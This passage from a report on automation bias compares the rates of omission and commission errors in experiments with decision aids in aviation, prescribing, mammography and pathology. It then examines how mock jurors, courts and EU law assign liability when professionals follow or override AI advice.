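One earlier failure cut the error rate from 20% to 5%, about the same as for unaided students in the first experiment. A longer run of correct diagnoses didn't make students more likely to accept the wrong one. In the groups that went through 20 correct diagnoses, students who had seen the early failure took about that long to regain their trust, but they kept opening 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% among students who had seen no failure.

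Most of the errors came from poor attention. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three reported a normal nitrogen flow, which fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the actual flow was much lower. Only one student knew about the contradictions and discounted them. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall everything they had checked.

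Two earlier experiments by the same group, also with a simulated life-support system, gave commission error rates of 21% and 75%. The rate for much the same task ranges from 5% to 75%, depending partly on whether people have seen the aid fail, so a single experiment can't establish a typical rate even for one task.

### Aids that miss problems and aids that raise false alarms

An aid's error bias, the way it tends to fail, also affects which error people make. An aid that alerts on slight evidence gives people few chances to make omission errors and many to make commission errors. An aid that alerts only on strong evidence does the opposite. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) uses a simulated drone collision-avoidance task to examine how error bias affects people's trust in an aid and their dependence on it.

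The prescribing experiment suggests that false alarms cause more errors than misses when both are equally frequent. Each patient with failed alerts had one false alarm and one miss, and the increase in errors over the control rate was about twice as large for commission as for omission. The flight simulation also had equal numbers of both failures, but it can't confirm this because it had no control rate for commission errors. The medical students also encountered both kinds of failure from the same aid, so their results don't show what people would do with an aid that nearly always failed in one way.

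Operators become warier of whichever kind of failure they have often seen from an aid, so that kind probably becomes less likely to mislead them.

The evidence from mammography fits this. In the British CAD trial, readers had plenty of practice dismissing false marks, and a mark made them only 4.9 percentage points more likely to judge a harmless area suspicious. The medical students, who believed the alerts were highly accurate, were 56.9 points more likely to withhold a safe medicine after a false alert. The two groups also differed in experience and task, so the false alarm rate can't explain the whole difference.

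### Why many recent studies count only commission errors

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants used three features, such as the shape of the tail, to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

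This design is good at detecting commission errors because it records what people thought before the aid influenced them. It can't detect omission errors, because people answer before the absence of a recommendation could lead them to overlook something. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not assess omission errors, since participants who received no recommendation had no opportunity to revise their answers.

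The cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of rounds and the public sample in 9.0%. These rates look low partly because the total includes rounds in which the AI was right and so could not cause a commission error. The cadets' rate is based on 516 rounds, close to the roughly 524 expected if every easy round with AI advice was counted (236 cadets, five easy rounds each, AI advice in four of nine conditions). The advice was correct in about half of those rounds. In rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues found rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

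Some of the public's errors may have been reasonable, because people who would otherwise be guessing lose little by taking advice. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, members of the public identified 52% of the aircraft correctly, about as many as they would have by guessing.

Kahn and colleagues also conclude that people reject correct advice far more often than they follow wrong advice, because cadets did not switch to the AI's correct answer in 44.4% of rounds. That is 229 of the roughly 258 rounds with correct advice, or almost 90%. But cadets who had already given the right answer had no reason to switch. Cadets were right 77% of the time in practice, so in most of these rounds their answer probably already matched the AI's. The comparison is therefore not good evidence that overriding a correct aid is the more common mistake.

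A study of pathologists has a similar limitation. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a common DNA test. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates (7%), an expert who had been correct unaided moved to the wrong side along with the AI. In 29 others, the AI's correct estimate moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one.

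The AI gave a percentage for every image, so it could not cause an omission error in the original sense. The 7% is also a share of all the aided estimates, including those where the AI was right. If the AI was on the wrong side for 5 of the 20 images, for example, only 140 estimates could have produced the error, and the rate would be 27%.

However, some of the 38 changes might have happened without the AI. An expert who estimates 24% one week could easily estimate 27% two weeks later. The mammogram readers in the British trial changed their decisions on about 14% of the cancers between two readings. A control group that estimated twice without the AI would show how many of the changes came from ordinary inconsistency.

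Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias by how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgment, as a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues had proposed. Studies that use this measure have reported rates of 6% to 11% across several medical specialties. These rates leave out the problems that people miss because an aid is silent, so they don't measure automation bias in general.

Omission errors also take more work to study. Researchers need cases in which a problem definitely exists, an aid that fails to report it, and people who face the same cases without the aid. Lyell and colleagues had a panel of doctors and pharmacists write scenarios with one definite error each, and had other specialists review them. To study commission errors, researchers can ask a question, give a wrong answer and count how many people adopt it.

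### The rates side by side

The table lists rates from the experiments in this section and the earlier ones. "Own first answer" means that the researchers counted only people or models that were right before they saw the wrong advice.

| Task | Error | When the aid failed | Without the aid | Excess (points) | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight simulation, students | Omission | 41% | 3% | 38 | Yes |
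| Flight simulation, students | Commission | 65% | not measured | – | No |
| False engine-fire message, airline pilots | Commission | nearly all | not measured | – | No |
| Prescribing, medical students | Omission | 78% | 49% | 29 | Yes |
| Prescribing, medical students | Commission | 64% | 7% | 57 | Yes |
| Life-support faults, engineering students | Commission | 43% | 7% | 36 | Yes |
| CAD experiment of 2004, unmarked cancers | Omission | 79% | 54% | 25 | Partly, groups not random |
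| CAD experiment of 2004, marked healthy cases | Commission | 8% | 13% | −5 | Partly, groups not random |
| British CAD trial, cancers not marked correctly | Omission | 59% | 57% | 2 | Yes |
| Current AI, unflagged cancers (medians) | Omission | 61% | 29% | 32 | Partly, AI always second |
| Current AI, flagged healthy cases (medians) | Commission | 61% | 79% | −18 | Partly, AI always second |
| Wrong mammogram category | Commission | 55–80% | not measured | – | No |
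| AI-drafted replies to patients | Both | at least 65% | not measured | – | No |
| Choosing a car, misleading answer | Both | 53% | 7% | 46 | Yes |
| Aircraft identification, cadets and public | Commission | 8% and 18% | – | – | Own first answer |
| Tumour percentage, pathologists | Commission | 7% of all estimates | – | – | Own first answer |
| False search results, language models | Commission | 56% | – | – | Own first answer |

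The table has no row for flawed AI-written code because the experiments compared everyone who had an assistant with everyone who didn't, without separating good suggestions from bad ones. It also leaves out the second readers of mammograms because they never read the cases unaided.

Sorting the table by raw error rate would put the airline pilots first, although their experiment had no control. It would also put the 2004 CAD experiment, with 79% of unmarked cancers missed, well above the flight simulation, with 41%. The flight simulation had the higher excess error rate.

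Only the prescribing experiment and the two mammogram experiments with "partly" in the last column give a comparison for both errors. The excess was larger for commission errors in prescribing and for omission errors in mammography. The difference may come partly from what the aids prompted people to do. The prescribing alerts warned the student not to prescribe a particular drug, while a mark on a mammogram only prompts the reader to look again.

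The mammogram readers were generally reluctant to recall women when they had the software, which also makes omission errors look common and commission errors look rare. Adding the two excess rates largely cancels the effect of this reluctance, giving 25 − 5 = 20 points in the 2004 experiment and 32 − 18 = 14 points with current AI. These totals estimate how much worse readers distinguished cancers from healthy cases when the software was wrong, but we can't tell from them how much of that harm came from each error.

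When the alerts failed, students withheld more safe medicines and caught fewer dangerous ones. Greater reluctance to prescribe can't explain both results, because it would have led them to catch more dangerous medicines.

### From error rates to numbers of errors

A rate describes what people do once the aid has failed. How many errors people make in practice also depends on how often a problem is present and how often the aid fails on it. Let $N$ be the number of cases and $p$ the share that contain a problem. Let $u$ be the share of problems that the aid fails to flag, and $f$ the share of problem-free cases that it flags wrongly. With $e_o$ and $e_c$ as the excess error rates for omission and commission,

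$$\text{extra omission errors}=N\,p\,u\,e_o$$

$$\text{extra commission errors}=N\,(1-p)\,f\,e_c$$

Suppose a breast screening programme has 100,000 women, of whom 0.6% have cancer, and the aid fails to flag 15% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. The excess error rate is 30 percentage points for omission, close to the results of the two mammogram experiments, and 5 points for commission, close to the British trial's figure for harmless areas with marks.

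The aid fails to flag 90 of the 600 women with cancer in the programme, which causes readers to miss 27 cancers they would otherwise have found. It wrongly flags 9,940 of the 99,400 healthy women, which causes 497 needless recalls. Commission errors are about 18 times as common as omission errors, although readers are six times as likely to be misled by a missing flag as by a false one.

Test sets contain a far higher proportion of cancer cases than real screening does, so the next table applies the same error rates to 100,000 cases at different prevalences.

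| Share of cases with cancer | Extra omission errors | Extra commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% (screening) | 27 | 497 |
| 10% | 450 | 450 |
| 50% (test set) | 2,250 | 250 |

With the same aid, the same readers would therefore make nine omission errors for every commission error in the test set, but 18 commission errors for every omission error in screening. Researchers who only count the errors in a test set can be wrong about which error is more common in screening.

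The excess rates are the weakest inputs. If the British trial's figure for unmarked cancerous areas (4.7 points) is closer to the truth than 30, the programme has only about 4 extra omission errors. The commission figure could also be too high. With current AI, readers recalled fewer of the wrongly flagged women than they did unaided, and if that happened in practice, the aid would cause no extra commission errors. Readers may also behave differently when cancer is rare, in which case neither test-set rate would apply.

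The programme can also change the aid's threshold so that it flags more women. If the aid then missed only 5% of cancers but wrongly flagged 20% of healthy women, extra omission errors would fall from 27 to 9 and extra commission errors would rise from 497 to 994. This assumes that readers would follow the same share of flags, which they probably wouldn't if flags were more frequent.

Readers get much more practice with an aid's false flags than with its misses. A radiologist who reads 5,000 of these examinations a year would see about 500 false flags, but only four or five cancers that the aid failed to flag. Further tests settle most recalls within weeks, while an overlooked cancer may not be found until the next screening round, possibly by another radiologist. If experience of failure protects people, as it did in Manzey's second experiment, it should reduce commission errors more than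 omission errors. Adding a few test cases with missing flags to the normal workload, as the researchers at City University London suggested for CAD, would give readers some of the experience they lack.

The balance is similar in prescribing. Suppose that one in 50 of a hospital's prescriptions contains a serious error, and that its alert system misses a fifth of these errors and wrongly flags 5% of safe prescriptions. If doctors behaved like the medical students, in every 10,000 prescriptions they would miss about 11 more errors because the system gave no alert, and false alerts would stop patients from getting 279 safe medicines. Correct alerts would prevent about 65 errors. But three-quarters of the alerts would be false, and doctors who noticed this would probably start to dismiss alerts, including some of the correct ones.

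These counts also don't measure how harmful each error is. In the screening example, omission errors do more total harm if missing one cancer is worse than about 18 needless recalls, and most people probably think it is.

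## Blame and liability for following or overriding an aid

When someone is hurt after a professional used a decision aid, a court may have to decide whether the professional was careless. The professional's legal position depends on whether they followed the aid and whether its advice was correct.

| | The aid was right | The aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **She followed it** | Usually no harm and no lawsuit. If the patient does badly anyway, the aid's agreement supports her defence. | An omission or commission error. The plaintiff (the person suing) can point to the evidence she should have checked, and she can point to the aid. |
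| **She overrode it** | The plaintiff can show that the right answer was on her screen. | Usually no harm and no lawsuit. |

Jurors therefore hear almost only about overrides that went wrong. In the invented screening programme of 100,000 women, the aid flagged 510 cancers and 9,940 healthy women. If readers dismissed 90% of the false flags and 10% of the correct ones, they would make 8,946 correct dismissals and 51 wrong ones, a ratio of about 175 to one. Only the 51 wrong dismissals could lead to a lawsuit, and in each case the plaintiff could show the jury that the aid had flagged the right spot.

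### Radiologists who missed what the AI flagged

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested how jurors judge a radiologist sued for missing an abnormality in a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 people read about a missed brain bleed and another 682 read about a missed cancer. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of five versions of the case, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff.

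| Version of the case | Sided with the plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with the plaintiff, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, but 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had flagged the abnormality, the share siding with the plaintiff rose by 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. The odds roughly doubled in both cases.

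When the AI had also missed the abnormality, the share fell by 6 points and 2 points, and AuntMinnie reports that the AI's miss neither helped nor harmed the defence. But each version had only about 130 readers. For the bleed, the true effect could be anything from a drop of about 18 points to a rise of about 6, so a radiologist who makes an omission error may, at best, get a little less blame than one who misses the same bleed without an aid.

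Jurors have some reason to be harsher when the AI flagged the finding, because a flag on the right spot suggests that the finding was visible. The flag is weaker evidence of this if the AI often flags healthy tissue. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI "gets everything perfect". The results for the bleed fit this, since participants were no longer harsher once they learned that half of the AI's positive results were wrong. The same information made less difference in the cancer case.

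In everyday screening, far more than half of all flags are false, and in the invented programme 95% are. A defence lawyer who could cite such a figure might do better than the experiment implies, though nobody has tested this.

The other disclosed figure, the share of an AI's negative results that are wrong, is hard to interpret without knowing how common the disease is. If one scan in 100 shows a bleed, a useless AI that never flags anything is wrong in 1% of its negative results. If one scan in ten shows a bleed, the same 1% means that the AI catches about nine bleeds in ten. Jurors who heard "1%" became more lenient, probably because they thought that a very good system had also missed the bleed, but they could not have known how good it was without knowing how many patients had bleeds.

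### Reading the scan twice

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up that the same group published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The case was again the missed brain bleed, and the AI had flagged the scan in both versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the result and again afterward, and concluded both times that there was no bleed.

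According to the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the plaintiff when the radiologist had read the images once, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had read them twice (p = 0.0002). Penn State says jurors were "almost 50% more likely" to side with the plaintiff after a single reading, but the increase calculated from these counts is 41%.

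The 53% is close to the 56% in the first study's version without AI. The two figures come from different samples, but they suggest that the penalty for overriding a correct alert largely disappears if the radiologist has formed an independent opinion first. Participants probably took the extra reading as a sign of care, though a stricter juror might have blamed the radiologist more for missing the bleed twice, the second time with an alert on the screen.

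The experiment doesn't show whether jurors were responding to the second reading or to the first one being independent. The preprint allows for both explanations. A third version, in which the radiologist reads the scan twice after seeing the alert, would separate the two explanations.

The two-reading routine resembles the instructions for the Second Look software, which told radiologists to read the films first and look at the marks afterwards. A hospital that follows such a routine may therefore reduce both its doctors' reliance on the aid and their risk in court. However, an aid that needs two readings may not save time. It is also unknown whether a second reading would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

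### Doctors who accepted or rejected a dose

The radiologists in these cases all failed to report something. When a doctor follows an AI's treatment advice and gives the patient a drug, a mistake is closer to a commission error. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this case with a representative sample of American adults in March 2020.

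Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital routinely used an approved system called Oncology-AI, which recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or five times as much. The doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating means less risk of liability.

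Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults in 2023 and 248 physicians at German university hospitals in 2023–24. They included physicians because German courts appoint independent medical experts whose opinions often decide the case, while American juries weigh experts hired by each side.

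The table lists the average ratings by the dose the patient received. The paper prints the third rating for German physicians as "60.07", which must be a misprint for 6.07.

| Dose given | Oncology-AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The same dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | The nonstandard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
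| Nonstandard | The same dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | The standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Both papers conclude that people give credit for standard care and for agreement with the AI. In the 2020 American ratings, the AI's agreement added 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, almost twice the 0.68 points that the standard dose added whatever the AI advised. Participants thought it more reasonable to give five times the usual dose on a computer's advice than to give the usual dose against it.

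Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American results as a replication. The pattern is the same, but the effect of the AI's agreement was only 0.42 points in 2023, about a third of its size in 2020. Americans may have become less impressed by medical AI, but the two surveys also used different wording and recruitment companies, which may explain some of the drop.

Another reason for caution about the 2020 figures is that Tobia and colleagues excluded a third of those who finished the survey, mostly for failing comprehension checks. If the four versions started with equal numbers, the researchers excluded about 22% of the people who read that the doctor accepted standard advice and 45% of those who read that the doctor rejected nonstandard advice, so the people who remained in the two groups may have differed. Tobia and colleagues report that the results hold with everyone included.

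German physicians, acting as court experts, rated the fictional doctor higher than either sample of the general public did. They considered following the AI's advice equally reasonable whether it recommended the standard dose or the fivefold dose. German adults gave more weight to whether the doctor chose the standard dose than to whether the doctor followed the AI.

In Tobia and colleagues' experiment, the two best-rated decisions were the ones in which the doctor followed advice that turned out to be wrong, so people judged following a wrong aid less harshly than overriding a right one. Neither experiment included a doctor without AI, so it's unclear from the ratings whether accepting the advice protected the doctor or rejecting it counted against him. Bernstein's study included such a doctor, and most of the difference there came from the penalty for overriding.

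### Omission bias

In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) studied how people judge harm from acting compared with harm from failing to act. They gave 57 students a story about John, a tennis player who knows that his opponent Ivan is allergic to an ingredient in the house salad dressing. In some endings John recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing while Ivan orders it. Ivan falls ill either way, as John intended. Thirty-seven students (65%) judged the silence less immoral than the recommendation, and only one judged it worse. When asked to imagine that Ivan sued, 34 would have made John pay more for recommending the dressing than for staying silent.

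Spranca and colleagues call this omission bias. They argue that the distinction is usually sensible because people who fail to act often don't know better or don't intend harm. They say many people, however, apply it even when knowledge and intention are the same. In another experiment, 48 people imagined being a doctor. An infection had a 20% chance of causing brain damage, and the treatment had a 15% chance. In a second version, the risks were swapped. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated the riskier option at −38 when it meant doing nothing and at −52 when it meant treating the patient.

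Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the tennis story and a similar one with 313 Americans, each of whom saw only one ending of each story. Participants still judged harm by action as more immoral than harm by inaction, by a little under half a standard deviation. This answers the criticism that the effect appears only when people compare the two endings side by side. Critics also doubt that the bias extends to decisions in general. A malpractice case differs from these stories because the doctor means well.

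If omission bias applied directly, people would blame a doctor more for harming a patient by acting on a false alarm than for missing a problem because the aid didn't flag it. None of the mock-juror experiments compared these two errors, since the radiologists in them all failed to report something and the oncologists all gave a drug.

The experiments do fit the explanation Spranca's participants gave for their judgments. Most of those who judged omissions less harshly thought that a person who does nothing plays a smaller part in causing the harm. Spranca and colleagues also found that people excuse omissions partly because the harm would have happened even if the person had been absent or unaware. When the AI does not flag the bleed, the radiologist has this excuse, since the bleed would have gone unreported without her. When the AI flags the bleed, she is aware of the possibility, and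 her decision stops the finding from reaching the treating doctor. Overriding the AI then resembles an action, although she reports nothing in either case.

If this is right, people treat the aid's advice as the default and departing from it as an act that needs a justification, which would also explain the oncologists' ratings. Nobody has measured whether jurors see an override as more of a cause than a miss, so this is only a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by varying whether the aid recommends treating or waiting, and whether the doctor follows the advice. Omission bias predicts more blame when the doctor treats, while a default effect predicts more blame when the doctor departs from the aid.

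### American malpractice law

In an American malpractice case, the patient must prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. The traditional test for breach is professional custom. According to a legal handbook quoted by Tobia and colleagues, a doctor must "exercise the skill and knowledge normally possessed" by other doctors. Courts in some states now ask what a reasonable physician would have done, which allows a jury to find that the usual practice was itself careless.

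The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen applied the custom test to AI in a 2019 article in the medical journal *JAMA*. They considered every combination of standard or nonstandard advice, right or wrong advice, and a doctor who follows or rejects it. Four of the eight combinations end in harm:

- The AI correctly recommends standard care and the doctor rejects it. The doctor is probably liable.
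- The AI wrongly recommends standard care and the doctor follows it. The doctor is probably not liable.
- The AI correctly recommends nonstandard care and the doctor rejects it. The doctor is probably not liable.
- The AI wrongly recommends nonstandard care and the doctor follows it. The doctor is probably liable.

On this analysis, only the care the patient received matters, not whether the doctor agreed with the AI. Price and his colleagues concluded that the "safest" way to use medical AI is "as a confirmatory tool" (quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*). They saw this as a drawback, because an AI that only confirms what doctors already do can't improve care.

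The mock jurors disagreed with the third and fourth predictions. In 2020 they rated the doctor who followed nonstandard advice as more reasonable than the one who rejected it, and in 2023 they rated the two about equally. A real jury would also hear expert witnesses explain what doctors normally do, which would probably bring its verdict closer to the legal analysis.

Most legal experts hold a professional responsible for the final decision when AI only assists, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, but some argue that ignoring an accurate and widely used AI could become negligent. American law has a precedent in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, although most tugs did not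 carry them at the time.

Relying on an automated system is not in itself a defence. In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), a military aircraft flying on autopilot collided with a small private plane, and the court held that the autopilot did not relieve the pilot of his duty to keep a lookout. The case is the legal counterpart of an omission error, since the pilot had left the lookout to a machine that could not detect other aircraft.

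Few published court decisions involve doctors who followed or overrode a medical AI. Most malpractice cases settle out of court, and those that go to trial take years. Tacconelli and colleagues say they used fictional cases partly because real ones are scarce. The mock-juror results may still matter to doctors who never go to trial, because lawyers negotiate settlements with the likely verdict in mind.

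### Sanctions on lawyers

Courts have decided far more cases about lawyers who relied on AI, because a judge can punish an improper filing without a separate lawsuit. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her legal claims. If she hasn't made that inquiry, the court may sanction her.

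In *Mata v. Avianca*, which involved ten fabricated decisions, Judge Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty. He found nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he faulted the lawyers for failing to check its output and for standing by the fabricated decisions after the court had questioned them.

A commission error is harder to excuse under the rule than under malpractice law. The judge doesn't have to find that the false citation harmed anyone, or ask whether other lawyers make the same mistake. Checking a citation is also quick and conclusive, so a lawyer, unlike a radiologist, can hardly argue that a careful colleague would have missed the error.

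Rule 11 and the state rule on verifying citations don't cover omission errors. A client whose best argument was left out could sue for malpractice, but would normally have to prove that the argument would have changed the result. Most states also have a professional conduct rule requiring lawyers to disclose binding court decisions directly against their client, but only decisions "known to the lawyer". A lawyer whose AI draft leaves out such a decision, and who never finds it, has not broken that rule.

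Courts can also penalise a lawyer for failing to notice someone else's invented citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief full of fabricated quotations. It refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers had not pointed out the fabrications before the court did.

### Product liability in the European Union

A patient may prefer to sue the company that made the aid. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes this easier for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and states explicitly that software, including AI, is a product. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

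A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. A defect could be hard to show in a decision aid, because nobody expects screening software to find every cancer. A patient whose cancer it missed would need more than the miss itself, such as evidence that the software performs worse than its manufacturer claimed. Under the directive, courts can order the manufacturer to disclose documents. They must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

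Under the directive, a manufacturer also remains fully liable when a third party's act or omission contributed to the damage. If defective software misses a cancer and the radiologist misses it too, the patient can claim full compensation from the manufacturer, who may then try to recover part of it from the radiologist or the hospital under national law. The patient can still sue the radiologist for negligence.

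The directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial losses. A client who loses money in a lawsuit because of an AI-drafted brief therefore cannot claim compensation under it.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on someone's fault. It would have let courts presume, in certain cases, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal makes little difference to decision aids, because the proposal's preamble excluded cases in which the AI only gave advice and a person made the decision. Each country's negligence law still governs claims against professionals.

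### Whether the incentives favour following the aid

The mock-juror results suggest that a radiologist takes a legal risk by dismissing an alert. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, argues in the Penn State article that this risk pushes radiologists to agree with the AI, and that patients then experience anxiety and have unnecessary tests. The risk would reduce overrides of correct alerts but increase commission errors. The absence of an alert gives little or no legal protection, so a radiologist has about as much legal reason to search an unflagged scan as she would without the aid.

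The size of the push can be estimated. A radiologist who thinks only of her own interests will dismiss a flagged finding if

$$q\times s\times v\times L<c$$

where $q$ is the chance that the finding is real, $s$ the chance that a patient whose disease she missed will sue, $v$ the chance that the jury sides with the patient, $L$ what she loses if it does, and $c$ what a needless recall costs her. In the brain-bleed experiment, the AI's flag raised $v$ from 56.3% to 72.9%. The highest $q$ at which she would still dismiss the finding then falls by 23%, for example from 2.0% to about 1.5%.

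This change is small compared with the effect a flag should have as evidence. In the invented example for the best decision threshold, an alarm cut the threshold to a ninth of its value, even with lawsuits left out of the calculation. A stronger legal incentive exists without AI, because the patient bears most of the burden of a needless recall, which keeps $c$ small.

The law's custom test favours rejecting unusual advice from an AI, while the American jurors' ratings favour following it or are neutral. Both favour following an AI that recommends standard care, even when the doctor has good reason to think the patient needs something else. Tobia and colleagues add that a doctor should consider how likely each option is to cause harm, since a patient who recovers has no reason to sue.

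It is much less clear whether professionals respond to these incentives. *The omission strategy* proposes that people prefer harmful omissions to harmful acts because they expect others to judge omissions less severely. If so, people adjust their choices to the blame they expect, but the proposal concerns moral choices in general rather than the use of decision aids.

Liu and Wu (2026) tested the effect of responsibility more directly in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They randomly assigned 96 Chinese physicians to four groups of 24. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, then saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise the diagnosis. The groups differed in what the researchers told them about responsibility.

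| Statement about responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| None (control) | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI's developers share responsibility equally | 49.6% |
| Reminders of responsibility when the physician and the AI disagree | 71.7% |

In Liu and Wu's study, telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no difference, perhaps because they already assumed it. Airline pilots did no better either when Mosier and Skitka's group tried to make them more accountable. Physicians who shared responsibility agreed with the AI more often than the control group and were less accurate, though the difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility made the physicians less vigilant, but did not measure how responsible they felt.

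The physicians who received reminders were 12.5 points more accurate than the control group (p = 0.004). They also agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often, so following the AI more often can't by itself explain the lower accuracy under shared responsibility. The reminder may have worked simply by making physicians think again at the right moment. The experiment didn't separate correct advice from incorrect advice, so it can't show how often physicians made commission errors. The participants also couldn't be sued for their decisions.

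Surveys suggest that doctors expect to resist the pressure. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a literature review, reports that most physicians said they would rely on their own or a colleague's judgment if an AI disagreed with them. The review found only three studies that examined malpractice and four that examined liability. Doctors' predictions of their own behavior are also weak evidence, since the airline pilots gave the right answer about engine fires in a questionnaire after doing the opposite in the simulator.

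Records from clinics are better evidence. In the German screening study, radiologists rejected 52% of the safety-net alerts. Each rejection left a record that the software had marked an area and the radiologist had judged the examination normal, which is the situation that mock jurors punished most. The radiologists had read the images before the alert appeared, so an American jury might have treated them leniently. German courts also rely on medical experts instead of juries. Still, if fear of liability strongly influenced radiologists to follow the aid, they would probably have accepted more than half of the alerts.

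In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, participants held a hospital more responsible for harm, and were more likely to say they would complain or sue, when AI was involved than when a physician had acted alone. These reactions were weaker when physicians had worked interactively with the AI. A hospital that wants to avoid complaints therefore has a reason to keep a doctor involved in the decision, whether or not the doctor catches the aid's mistakes.
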